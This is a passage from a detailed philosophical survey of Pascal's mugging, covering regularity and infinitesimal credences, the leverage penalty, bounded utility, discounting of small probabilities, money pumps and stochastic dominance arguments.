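Pruss also objects that infinitesimal probabilities contain more detail than the situation determines. He claims that rescaling the infinitesimal parts of all the probabilities would not change any decision based on expected utility. Bottazzi and Katz answer that the rescaled probabilities fall outside the class to which the standard theorems about hyperreals apply. They add that several models of the same process can each be useful, so the lack of a unique one matters little.

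People who give some possible events probability zero have to explain why a decay at exactly noon seems more likely than a contradiction, when both have the same probability. Easwaran suggests that the two differ in whether they belong to the person's set of live possibilities, or in the person's conditional credences. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to proposals of this kind, which rank possible events above impossible ones but get other comparisons wrong.

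### What the rule leaves open

A real-valued credence of zero can be reasonable for something possible, such as a radium atom decaying at exactly noon, because that moment is one point among uncountably many. A decay within a second of noon has an ordinary positive probability. The mugger's promise, "this man will give me 1,000 quadrillion happy days", is a similarly broad claim, which could come true in many different ways. Still, Pascal needs more than bare possibility to rule out a credence of zero in the promise. It is enough if he can describe evidence that might turn up and would persuade him.

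Even then, regularity does not determine how small his credence should be. Both 1 in 10 quadrillion and 1 in 3^^^^3 satisfy the rule. For any fixed positive real credence, the mugger can promise enough happy days to make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation. No finite promise is large enough if the credence is infinitesimal, because any finite number of happy days multiplied by an infinitesimal is worth less than one day. An infinitesimal credence would therefore let Pascal obey the rule and keep his wallet, unless the mugger promised infinite bliss.

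But an infinitesimal credence is almost as hard to raise as a credence of zero. Easwaran points out that it will stay infinitesimal after any evidence whose probability isn't itself infinitesimal. Waking up younger on six mornings would multiply Pascal's odds by a quintillion, and his credence in the promise would still be infinitesimal. If he adopted regularity so that evidence could change his mind about the mugger, an infinitesimal credence defeats that purpose.

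Regularity does not require a positive probability for contradictory promises, so the promise of a round square cake can still have probability zero. What it requires is less clear when the contradiction is hidden, as with the largest prime. If the payer is not certain that there is no largest prime, regularity requires a positive credence under Hájek's preferred reading, while Carnap's version allows zero.

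Regularity also doesn't require the same credence for every promise. Pascal may find a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days less likely than a promise of 1,000 days, and a million quadrillion less likely still. Under regularity, his credence can fall at any rate as long as it never reaches zero.

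## The case for lowering the probability as the promise grows

Baumann thinks people are less likely to keep larger promises, so Pascal need not name a single credence in advance. He can wait to hear how much is promised and then judge that promise.

Baumann compares the mugging to a game in which two people each name a number and the higher one wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. In a variant, the first player names *n*, the second names *m*, and the second wins if *m* × 1/*n* is above 1. This is the same game, because the second player still wins by naming the larger number. When the mugger asks for a credence of 1 in *n* before he names the reward, he makes Pascal go first.

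To turn down every offer, Pascal needs his credence to satisfy

credence × payoff < price

however large the payoff is. The wallet holds 10 livres, so he can refuse 20,000 livres if his credence in getting them is below 1 in 2,000, which is half of the 1 in 1,000 he gave to the promise of 100 livres. For happy days the price is one day, so his credence in a promise of *x* days must stay below 1/*x*.

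An offer's expected value can keep growing even if the credence falls as the promise grows. Suppose Pascal gives a promise of *x* days a credence of 1/(10^9 × √*x*). For 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) days, his credence is 1 in 10^18, and the offer is worth one day in expectation. If the mugger then promises 100 times as much, Pascal's credence falls only tenfold, and the offer is worth ten days.

### A credence for every number of days

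Hiller and Hasan have their mugger ask Pascal for a function that gives a credence for each number of days he might promise. Pascal thinks the chance of even one day of bliss is about one in a billion, and he suggests

credence in *x* days = 1 / (10^6 × (*x* + 1,000))

For a promise of 1,000 days, this gives a probability of 1 in 2 billion, so the offer is worth half a millionth of a day. For 1,000 quadrillion days, the probability is about 1 in 10^24, and the offer is worth almost a millionth of a day. No promise can be worth a full millionth of a day, because its expected value is a millionth of a day multiplied by *x*/(*x* + 1,000), which is always less than 1.

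The mugger then asks what his offer is worth before he has named a number. Pascal has to guess what the man will promise, and he puts the chance of a promise of *n* days at 1/2^*n*. The value of the offer is then the sum, over every *n* from 1 upwards, of

*n* / (2^*n* × 10^6 × (*n* + 1,000))

The fractions *n*/2^*n* add up to 2, and *n* + 1,000 is close to 1,000 for the small values of *n* that contribute most, so the total is about 2 × 10^-9 of a day. Hiller and Hasan give 1 × 10^-9, which is roughly the sum of the first two terms, but Pascal should keep his wallet under either figure.

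At this point the mugger introduces his Boss, who has much greater powers. Whenever he would promise *x* days, he says, 2^*x* others like him will silently promise Pascal the same. None of them is less likely to deliver than he is, so each term of the sum has to be multiplied by 2^*n*. This cancels the 2^*n* in the denominator and leaves

*n* / (10^6 × (*n* + 1,000))

These terms climb towards a millionth of a day, so a little over a million of them add up to a whole day, and the sum grows without limit. Pascal gives the story about the Boss a chance of only 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing an infinite sum by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite.

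The Boss's trick works because Pascal tied his credence to the number of days each promisor offered, while the total grew much faster. If he had applied the same function to the total, *n* × 2^*n* days, each possible offer would again have been worth less than a millionth of a day, and so would their average. But he would then have to recognise every way a mugger might enlarge an offer without seeming to.

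Pascal instead changes the function, replacing *x* with 2^*x* in the denominator. Even with all the extra promisors, the sum now comes to about 5 × 10^-8 of a day. He also divides by 10 quadrillion because he doubts the story, which leaves about 5 × 10^-24 of a day (the article prints 10^-25). The mugger hints that the Boss may have further powers.

Pascal concludes that he faces a four-way dilemma. If his credence in the mugger's promise never drops below some positive number, the mugger can promise enough to outweigh his doubt. If it falls only as fast as the reward rises, the mugger can build something like a St Petersburg game. Pascal can make it fall faster, but the choice is ad hoc if he keeps revising the rate to meet each new offer. If he refuses to assign a credence, he has to explain why he assigns them to other claims. Hiller and Hasan escape the dilemma by setting rival offers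 against the mugger's. A defender of Baumann needs an independent reason for the credence to fall fast enough.

### Liars and large numbers

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from 2010, objects that the mugger would use the same means to supply any amount. If Pascal doubts the promise because he doubts that magic exists, his doubt should be as strong for 1,000 days as for 1,000 quadrillion.

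A mugger with unlimited power, who would keep every promise he could make, would deliver *x* days on request for any *x*. So before the mugger names a number, Pascal's credence that he would deliver *x* days on request must be at least as high as his credence that the mugger has unlimited power. If the first credence is below 1/*x* for every *x*, the second must be below every positive real number. Baumann's answer then leads back to a credence of zero, or an infinitesimal one, in something that seems possible.

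Pascal can avoid this if the number the mugger names is itself evidence against him. Hiller and Hasan's mugger accepts that hearing the promise gives Pascal new information. A reader of Yudkowsky's original post suggested that this information might count against the mugger because, once a number is too large for anyone to check, a liar can make it as large as he likes.

Suppose Pascal starts with a credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the man would keep any promise. For a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days to be a bad bargain, Pascal has to think a liar is more than 100 times as likely as a real wizard to name that number. This is believable, since a real wizard could probably get the wallet by offering an extra century. But for a promise of 10^30 days, the liar would have to be more than 100 trillion times as likely to name the number, and nobody knows enough about how a real wizard would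 behave to justify that ratio.

A round number of victims might also be evidence that the mugger is lying. In *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, another LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that people who invent numbers tend to choose round ones, whereas the number of victims in a real universe would rarely be round. Another replied that a mugger who can kill any number of people can choose a round number too.

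A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't produce the required decline either. In a common formal version of that preference, each additional bit in the shortest full description of a hypothesis halves its starting probability. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe therefore starts at about 1 in a googol (10^100). Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) suggests that this could deal with a mugger who offers to save a googol lives, since fully describing his universe and motives might well take more than 332 bits.

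But a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. To offset a promise of that many lives, the description would have to be more than a googol bits long, yet one word is enough to name the number. In a related result, Peter de Blanc proved that, under quite general conditions, credences with a computable lower bound fall too slowly to keep expected utility finite if utility is unbounded.

Yudkowsky also thinks the mugger's offer in Bostrom's version is too small to show the problem. He would readily give less than 1 chance in 10^18 that a random person has such powers, and at those odds 1,000 quadrillion happy days are not worth handing over a wallet for.

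### The leverage penalty

In an October 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson proposed another reason for the decline. He suggested that whether many people get hurt may have little to do with what a random person claims they can bring about. Yudkowsky later developed this into a "leverage penalty", under which the credence that one can affect *N* people falls in proportion to 1/*N*.

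The penalty follows from a counting argument. Suppose at most one person can control any given person's fate. In a population of *M*, at most *M*/*N* people can then each control the fates of *N* people. Someone who knows nothing about their own place in the population therefore has at most a 1/*N* chance of being one of them.

Yudkowsky's more generous version allows up to 10 people to share responsibility for an event, and up to 10 such events to determine a person's fate. Each person therefore has at most 100 links to those who decide their fate, and a population of *M* has at most 100 × *M* links. Anyone with power over *N* people uses *N* links, so at most 100 × *M*/*N* people can have such power, and the chance of being one of them is at most 100/*N*. In a population of a million, for instance, at most 100,000 people could each share control over the fates of 1,000.

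If the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, the payer's starting credence is therefore at most 100 in a googolplex, and the offer is worth at most 100 lives. Promising more lives would not raise this limit.

However, a limit of 100 lives does not justify keeping five dollars. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a payer who gives exactly a 1/*N* chance to an offer to save *N* lives for five dollars calculates that he is buying one expected life for five dollars. He then bargains the mugger down to a penny for one five-hundredth of the lives. The expected number of lives saved, summed over all possible offers, is also still infinite, since a 1/*N* chance of saving *N* lives adds one life, a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of saving *N* + 1 adds another, and so on. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty and expects the sum to converge. He calls this his best idea for an AI's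 starting probabilities, but describes the problem as "wide-open".

The counting argument applies to Yudkowsky's mugger much better than to Bostrom's. If one person controls a googolplex fates, a vast number of other people cannot have the same control. But everyone could trade a wallet for 1,000 quadrillion happy days of their own without anyone having unusual power over others. Counting days instead of people doesn't help. A day on which someone decides their next 10^18 days must be rare among days, but everyone who lived that long could have had one early in life, so its rarity gives Pascal no reason to doubt that he is one of these people.

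The argument also assumes that only a few people decide each person's fate. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* imagined a being who runs simulated civilisations one after another and makes offers to a few people in each. For five dollars, the being will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Many people could have this power, because each can make a tiny difference to the same later lives, but the total at stake is still enormous. The writer Gwern points out in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that if there are infinitely many people, everyone could be in a position to affect *N* others.

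### When no evidence could be enough

Gwern also objects that the penalty makes people absurdly pessimistic about ordinary problems. Billions or trillions of people may live after us, so humanity would have to start out believing that its chance of doing anything about global warming is one in hundreds of billions or trillions.

But evidence can overcome a low starting probability. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so about 40 bits can bring a one-in-a-trillion claim to even odds. Yudkowsky applies this to humanity as a whole. About 100 billion people have lived, and he supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life. The penalty gives anyone a starting chance of around 1 in 10^68 of being among the few early people on whom all that life depends. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he argues that looking around the room provides more than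 that if only early humans have experiences like ours.

With a starting credence of 1 in a googolplex, the payer would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Yudkowsky supposes that the senses deliver a million bits of data a second and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, so no single bit of data can carry more than about 40 bits of evidence. A century of life would then provide at most about 1.3 × 10^17 bits of evidence, a negligible fraction of what the payer needs, and the payer should suspect a hallucination long before the evidence could justify even odds.

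Yudkowsky calls someone in this position a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. In his story, the mugger tears open the sky to reveal an image of himself at a keyboard. The Muggle accepts that the mugger may well run the universe as a simulation, but remains certain that he will not save a googolplex lives in exchange for five dollars.

A few days after the mugging, one of the Muggle's colleagues at a physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, as long as humanity does not destroy itself first. The Muggle therefore has to reject them, however well they do in experiments. This case is more damaging than the mugging because the equations have all the support that a scientific theory normally needs. The previous objection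 to a credence of zero, that no evidence could ever change it, applies almost as strongly to a credence of 1 in a googolplex.

Hiller and Hasan's two functions give very different results under the same calculation. The original one gives 1,000 quadrillion days a credence of about 1 in 10^24, which takes 80 bits of evidence to overcome. Eight mornings of waking up a year younger would be enough, if each favoured the promise by 1,000 to 1. The revised function, which Pascal adopts to deal with the Boss, would require about 10^18 bits for the same number of days. That is roughly eight times what a century of sensory evidence could supply, so Pascal keeps his wallet but could not learn in his lifetime that such a promise was true.

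### Paying when the sky opens

The payer can respond to evidence by handing over the money without believing the promise. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times as likely if the mugger is telling the truth as if he is not. A credence of 1 in a googolplex then rises to a billion in a googolplex. With a googolplex lives promised, the expected value is a billion lives, so the payer should hand over the five dollars. The result would be the same for any larger number of lives, because only the strength of the evidence matters.

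This works only if the credence is exactly inversely proportional to the number of lives promised. If it fell with the square of that number, the offer would still be worth almost nothing after the sky opened. If it fell more slowly than the number rose, the mugger could win without producing any evidence.

Gwern defends a proportional decline on other grounds. Suppose the mugger splits one request for $20 into 2,000 requests for a penny, each with a correspondingly smaller reward. A payer whose credence falls faster than the reward rises might accept all the small offers and reject the large one, even though the totals are the same. Gwern considers this inconsistent. But the payer may have good reason to think the mugger can keep small promises and not large ones, just as Pascal thought the mugger might have 100 livres but not 20,000.

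Yudkowsky finds it suspicious that the payer gives away five dollars while thinking it almost certain that this will do no good. In his imagined conversation, he responds to the torn sky by reconsidering how he arrived at such a low probability. Someone with well-calibrated credences should hardly ever see strong evidence for a claim they had singled out in advance and given 1 chance in 10^100. If they do, Yudkowsky thinks their original estimate was probably wrong, and they should correct it instead of mechanically updating.

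The mugger then tries to collect the money without producing the evidence. He says that if a torn sky would convince the payer, the payer's present credence cannot be lower than the chance of seeing a torn sky and rightly being convinced by it. That chance is far greater than 1 in a googolplex. The argument uses the same multiplication rule that kept Pascal from assigning zero probability to a promise if he could imagine evidence for it.

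Yudkowsky admits that his answer breaks the rules of probability. He defends it by arguing that people have limited computing power and cannot work out everything their beliefs imply. They may therefore discover that an estimate was wrong when something surprising happens, but the mugger has to make it happen and cannot just ask them to imagine it. This fairly describes how people correct their mistakes, but it weakens the claim that 1 in a googolplex was ever the payer's real credence, since the payer already knows what would make them abandon it.

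Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017), would also refuse before the sky opens and pay afterwards, but he calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack". He thinks the chance that the mugger is genuine is well above five in a googolplex even at the start. He would refuse at that point because paying for unsupported claims encourages people to make them, just as robbers carry guns because people hand over their wallets to robbers with guns. Once the man has torn open the sky, he has very little to gain by lying, since anyone who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars.

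Mowshowitz replaces the penalty with two rules. The first is to avoid rewarding people for naming larger numbers. Saving 20,000 birds may deserve much more concern than saving 2,000 if someone can check the calculation, but not if a pamphlet writer made up the figure. The second is to apply Bayes' rule properly, which usually means heavily discounting evidence that seems to show one has enormous influence.

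A commenter objected that these reasons concern the ordinary world, and that unless the payer's credence is already extremely small, a chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any harm from encouraging a few more liars. Mowshowitz replied, among other things, that the payer's decision is linked to those of similar people in other worlds, including any the mugger might save, so a policy of refusing may matter on the same vast scale. He also replied that his credence in such an offer is that low before he meets the mugger, and that he may revise it inconsistently when someone makes the claim, as Yudkowsky allows. The second reply restores much of the penalty's intended effect. The first works only if the benefits of refusing grow as quickly as the mugger's promise, and Mowshowitz gives no calculation to show that they do.

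### Who has to supply the evidence

The opposite mistake is to give a claim too much probability before anyone has supported it. This was at issue in 2025, when the philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell disagreed about the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. If this is true, preventing extinction now could secure an extremely long future.

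Thorstad argued in an earlier paper that the case for the hypothesis was inconclusive. Chappell replied that an inconclusive case was not enough to dismiss the hypothesis, because even a 1 per cent chance that it is true could make preventing extinction enormously valuable. Suppose a project is worth one unit if the hypothesis is false and a million if it is true. If the hypothesis has a 1 per cent chance of being true, the project is worth about 10,000 units, but if the chance is one in a billion, the hypothesis adds only a thousandth of a unit.

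Thorstad objected that Chappell had given the hypothesis a substantial probability without offering significant new evidence. He held that strong and initially implausible claims need extensive argument before anyone gives them such a probability. As a parody, he described a coming "time of carols", which nobody would think deserved a probability of 1 per cent just because it was possible.

Chappell answered that he had used the 1 per cent only to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thought the chance negligible. He also denied that sceptics could treat their own low estimates as the default and put the whole burden of proof on the other side. He found the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. But he was inclined to treat Pascal's mugger much as Baumann does, taking astronomical stakes to imply a proportionately negligible probability.

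So Chappell accepts the declining credence for the mugger's promise but not for claims about the future of humanity. Thorstad is right that 1 per cent is not a modest default, since at most 100 mutually exclusive claims can each have that probability, and people can invent far more than 100 such claims about the future. But this does not show that any particular claim deserves a probability of one in a billion. The leverage penalty doesn't settle the matter either. Chappell may be able to tell from his surroundings that he is an early human, but he can't tell from them whether the risk of extinction will fall.

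## Whether a tiny chance of delivery should decide the choice

Suppose Pascal has done his best to doubt the mugger and still gives him 1 chance in 10 quadrillion of delivering 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The promise is then worth 100 happy days in expectation, and the wallet is worth one. Pascal can still refuse if he has left out what he could gain by refusing, overrated the value of so many days, or given weight to a chance he is entitled to ignore. Otherwise, he may have to accept that he should hand over the wallet.

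### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal has left out the equally wild rewards that might follow a refusal. They accept that his choice can change how likely a particular strange outcome is. For example, the wallet is more likely to grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if the mugger takes it home than if Pascal keeps it. But if Pascal keeps it, it is just as likely to fly into his own sink. Hiller and Hasan pair each outlandish result of paying with an equally likely and equally valuable result of refusing, so Pascal can leave both out of his calculation. In their view, the mugger's trick is to draw attention only to the results of paying.

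The mugger objects that Pascal could then ignore ordinary dangers too. A blow to the head might come at any of a quadrillion instants in the next few seconds, and the chance at any particular instant is minute. But stepping back makes a blow less likely at every one of those instants, and no opposing consideration offsets that benefit. Pascal therefore has a reason to step back, and he does so.

A bent coin suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's worry that the two sides would not quite cancel. The coin's real chance of landing heads is unlikely to be exactly 1/2, but someone who has no idea which way it is bent can still reasonably give heads a credence of 1/2. Hiller and Hasan rely on Pascal's ignorance in much the same way.

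However, Pascal does have some evidence, because the mugger has given his word. Hiller and Hasan answer that the request for a wallet is itself evidence against the mugger's powers. By Bayes' rule,

P(powers | request) = P(request | powers) × P(powers) / P(request)

Suppose Pascal initially assigns a probability of 1 in 10^15 to the mugger having the powers he claims. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 ordinary strangers in an alley would make this request, but only 1 in a million wizards would. The request then lowers Pascal's credence in the powers about a thousandfold, to 1 in 10^18. If a wizard would keep his word one time in ten, the offer's expected value is now a tenth of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet. But the mugger can restore the original expected value by promising a thousand times as much.

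The request therefore has to affect how paying compares with refusing, as well as Pascal's credence in the powers. Hiller and Hasan say it does, because a being with such powers is so unlikely to want a wallet that Pascal is no more likely to get his bliss by paying than by refusing. If they are right, the chances need not be exactly equal, since Pascal can refuse as long as his prospects after refusing are at least as good. But he then has to judge which of two kinds of wizard is more common, without having met either. If he decides that refusing has the better prospects, his choice still depends on wild hopes, which might make him turn down a genuine bargain.

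The stranger in the dialogue concedes that perhaps Pascal should take the offer if the two totals differed. A mugger who could tear open the sky might well make them differ.

### Fifty thousand trades

Rival possibilities are no help when everyone knows the odds. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. After *n* trades, the ticket gives

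10^*n* years with probability 0.999^*n*

Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and its probability only 0.1 per cent smaller, so the expected number of years of life grows almost tenfold. After 693 trades, the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, its owner has a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of getting 10^50,000 years of life and will almost certainly die that night.

Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. These judgements conflict if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who keeps transitivity must either turn down one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or prefer the last ticket to the first, which they call recklessness. Recklessness is almost the same as what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas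 mention that some philosophers give up transitivity instead, but they are not inclined to do so.

### A limit on what the days are worth

A person who thinks value has an upper limit will stop trading early. Suppose the value of *x* extra happy days, measured in ordinary happy days, is

1,000,000 × (1 − *e*^(−*x*/1,000,000))

A day is worth almost exactly 1, a million days are worth about 632,000, and no number of days is worth more than a million. With such a cap, Pascal keeps his wallet however much the mugger promises. Someone who values days this way accepts five of the devil's trades and ends up with a ticket that gives a 0.995 probability of 100,000 years. They refuse the sixth trade because a million years would be worth hardly any more, too little to justify the extra risk.

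That seems sensible, but people near the cap also make strange choices about ordinary risks. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a person chooses between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Since 10^10 years is so close to the cap, the extra happy years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away. The person therefore chooses the first bet, even though the probability of heads is one half.

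The cap also makes choices depend on the scale of the prizes. With the formula above, an even chance of three days is better than one day for certain. If both prizes are a million times larger, the preference reverses, because the certain million days are worth 632,000 and the even chance of three million is worth 475,000. Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*) accepts such reversals for money, because the first dollar can be more useful than the hundredth. But he finds it incoherent to say that additional units of moral value are worth less and less.

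One reply is to put a limit on utility but not on value. Pascal could think that every happy day is equally good and still dislike risk so much that the utility of extra days levels off. Beckstead and Thomas grant that this is possible but think it requires implausibly strong risk aversion. Some forms of risk aversion don't help. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, people adjust probabilities to reflect their attitude to risk. Someone who squares them would treat the mugger's 1 in 10^16 chance of delivering as 1 in 10^32, and the mugger could then win by promising more than 10^32 days.

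The cap causes more problems when the value at stake includes other people's lives. The closer the world's value is to the cap, the less any further improvement is worth. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could then be worth very little because many wonderful things had happened long ago in remote galaxies.

A cap on utility does not stop people from taking long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report an equally happy past but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. Its citizens can either give everyone alive a modest benefit if the history is accurate, or give one to only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the history is accurate, the world is already so close to the cap that benefits for everyone would add almost nothing. The citizens may therefore have to bet on the conspiracy theory.

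Bounding utility fits Bostrom's version of the story better than Yudkowsky's. The total value of one man's extra years might plausibly be limited, though Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical even of that. It is harder to believe that additional years of misery, or additional deaths of the kind Yudkowsky's threat involves, matter less and less. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that if the value of a world is the sum of the value in its lives, bounded theories imply that we should sometimes choose prospects that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

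### Treating small chances as zero

Pascal could instead leave the value of the days unlimited and keep his credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, but treat that chance as zero when deciding what to do. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in a letter of 1714, and Buffon later endorsed a fixed threshold below which people may ignore them.

Bradley Monton defends ignoring tiny probabilities because people live only once. Maximising expected value is usually justified by the claim that it gives better results over a long enough series of gambles, but Pascal's life is far too short for that. Even if he met such a mugger every second for 80 years and always paid, the chance that any of them would deliver is about 1 in 4 million. Wilkinson finds this argument fairly persuasive for people's own interests but weaker for moral choices, because so many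 people make moral choices that even very unlikely gambles sometimes succeed.

The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith argues that people cannot calculate with unlimited precision, so any decision rule has to tolerate small errors. Since people may ignore outcomes with probability zero, he concludes that they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would have to tolerate small errors too, which would double the margin, then triple it, and eventually let people ignore everything. According to Wilkinson, Smith himself prefers a threshold that varies between gambles. When a gamble has finitely many outcomes, this threshold falls below the probability of the least likely one, so it would not let people ignore the mugger's offer.

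A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because people can divide a large risk into small ones. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek credits Yoaav Isaacs with the objection that people who ignore small probabilities will accept enormous risks for tiny rewards. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million, and a button pays one livre but has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing whoever presses it. Someone who ignores that chance will press it every time. Over 2 million presses, the chance of dying is about 63 per cent.

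The natural reply is to judge the whole series of presses as a single choice. This requires a rule for which choices belong together, and different rules will give different answers about the same button.

Outcomes are just as easy to divide. An even chance of ten happy years is a chance of many slightly different decades, each of which may have a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest ranking a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. Pascal could then ignore the mugger's quadrillions, which lie at the extreme upper end, and still count the different decades.

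Chances just above the threshold count in full, wherever it lies. With a threshold of one in a million and no cap on value, the devil's customer accepts 13,808 trades and refuses the next. The ticket then has about a one-in-a-million chance of working, so stopping there is hardly more prudent than taking all 50,000 trades. Chances just below the threshold are ignored, so creating a single life with a probability slightly above it would be at least as good as creating 10^80 lives with a probability slightly below it.

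### How a trader could exploit the threshold

In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities violate an axiom called Independence. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one prospect to another should still prefer it when both depend on winning the same draw. A money pump exploits such a violation through a series of trades that each look good to the victim but together leave them with a loss.

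A simple pump might work on Pascal if he ignores any chance below 1 in 1,000. He prefers a 1 in 500 chance of a million happy days to 100 days for certain, because the gamble is worth 2,000 days in expectation. Now suppose he must first win a draw with a 1 in 10 chance to get either option. His chance of the million days falls to 1 in 5,000, which he ignores, so he now prefers the 1 in 10 chance of 100 days, which is still worth 10 days in expectation.

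Pascal starts with a ticket for the draw, whose prize is the gamble. Before the draw, a trader offers to change the prize to 100 certain days in exchange for one happy day, and Pascal accepts. If he loses the draw, he is a day worse off. If he wins, the trader offers to swap the 100 days for the original gamble in exchange for another day. The chance of a million days is 1 in 500 again, so Pascal accepts. He ends up with what he would have had without trading, minus two days.

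If Pascal looked ahead, he would expect to swap back and so would refuse the first trade. The trader could exploit this foresight too, by giving him a ticket for the 100 days with a free option to swap them for the gamble if the ticket wins. Pascal knows he would use the option, so the ticket amounts to a 1 in 5,000 chance of a million days, which he treats as worthless. He therefore gives up a day to have the option removed, although he could have kept that day and got the same result by not using the option.

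Pascal could avoid both losses by making a plan before the draw and sticking to it. But after winning, he would then have to turn down a gamble he prefers. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that the money pump against Independence undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities. This objection does not apply to people who maximise expected utility with a cap on utility, since they satisfy Independence.

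### Treating far-fetched chances as zero

Kaczmarek thinks the size of the probability is the wrong test. He would hand over his pocket change to a warlord who will release her medicine if it snows in Los Angeles, but not to a mugger who promises to save lives by magic, even if the two offers have the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits his beliefs about how the world works. If the magic worked, he would have to give up many of those beliefs.

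Kaczmarek's first proposal is to ignore outcomes that would require a large enough change to one's picture of the world. This causes trouble when someone is undecided between pictures. Suppose a device in someone's garage would destroy the world if string theory is true and would do nothing if a rival theory, loop quantum gravity, is true. The owner gives each theory a probability of 1/2. Destruction is a small departure from the first picture, which he scores as 1, and a large departure from the second, which he scores as 100. The average of 50.5 might be high enough for the owner to ignore the danger, which would be mad when there is a 1/2 chance that the device would destroy the world.

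Kaczmarek therefore counts an outcome as outlandish only if the pictures of the world in which it happens together have a tiny share of the person's credence. The owner of the device can no longer ignore the danger, but Pascal can treat the mugger's offer as a certain loss. Kaczmarek permits Pascal to do this but does not require it, so Pascal could also rationally pay.

This version has a clear advantage over giving the promise zero credence. If the mugger tore open the sky, Pascal would give much more credence to pictures of the world that include wizards, and wizards' powers would no longer be outlandish. But Pascal still needs a threshold for what counts as a tiny share, and he will treat two almost equally credible pictures very differently if they fall on opposite sides of it.

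The test also works less well for a promise that fits respectable science. Wilkinson imagines a donor choosing between malaria nets that will certainly save one life and research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, the research might one day support an enormous number of blissful lives. Kaczmarek expects a mugger who keeps raising the reward to end up promising something fantastical, because there are limits to what any individual can realistically do. A research institute with a long enough future may be able to keep raising the reward without making fantastical promises.

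### Whether intuition is a good guide

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because its implications seem absurd. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

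These mistakes are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1 per cent risk is too small to matter. They are a weaker reason to distrust the same feeling about a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is 100 trillion times smaller. People might be right to ignore a chance that small even if they are wrong to ignore a 1 per cent risk.

Birnbaum (2025), in *Against being fanatical*, gives intuition a larger role. He compares building a theory of choice to fitting a curve to data, where a simpler curve is better unless it fits the data too poorly. If the theory's verdicts in extreme cases are bad enough, it can include an exception for those cases. Such an exception would be awkward in the devil's trades, because it would have to begin between two tickets that differ in probability by only 0.1 per cent.

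### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, offers a reason to take many long shots that relies on stochastic dominance, a weaker principle than expected utility. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone agrees that the dominant option is better.

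Suppose someone must choose between saving one life for certain and a 1 in a billion chance of saving a vast number. Neither option dominates, since the first is more likely to save at least one person and only the second can save more. But suppose this person cares about the total value in the world, including the past and distant galaxies, and is very unsure how large that total is.

Take any target for that total. Saving one life makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short of the target by no more than one life. The gamble can make the difference if the rest of the world falls short by almost any amount, but it succeeds only one time in a billion. So the gamble gives a better chance of reaching the target if

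P(short by at most one life) < P(short by any amount) / 1,000,000,000

This holds for every target if the person's uncertainty is spread widely enough and very high and very low totals are not too improbable. In that case, a large enough prize makes the gamble dominant. According to Wilkinson, certain heavy-tailed, bell-shaped distributions meet the condition if their scale, a measure of width, is at least a billion lives.

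For a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the required scale is 10 million times greater. Tarsney therefore thinks that stochastic dominance can require people to take ordinary risks with a higher expected value while leaving them free to refuse Pascal's mugger. Bostrom's Pascal is also free to refuse because he is thinking only of his own happy days, and his uncertainty about how many he will otherwise have is not on the scale of quadrillions.

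Wilkinson suspects that, for people who care about the whole world, stochastic dominance alone requires some choices that look fanatical. Such people should give at least some credence to very wide probability distributions, and he argues that even a little makes their overall uncertainty wide enough for stochastic dominance to require those choices.

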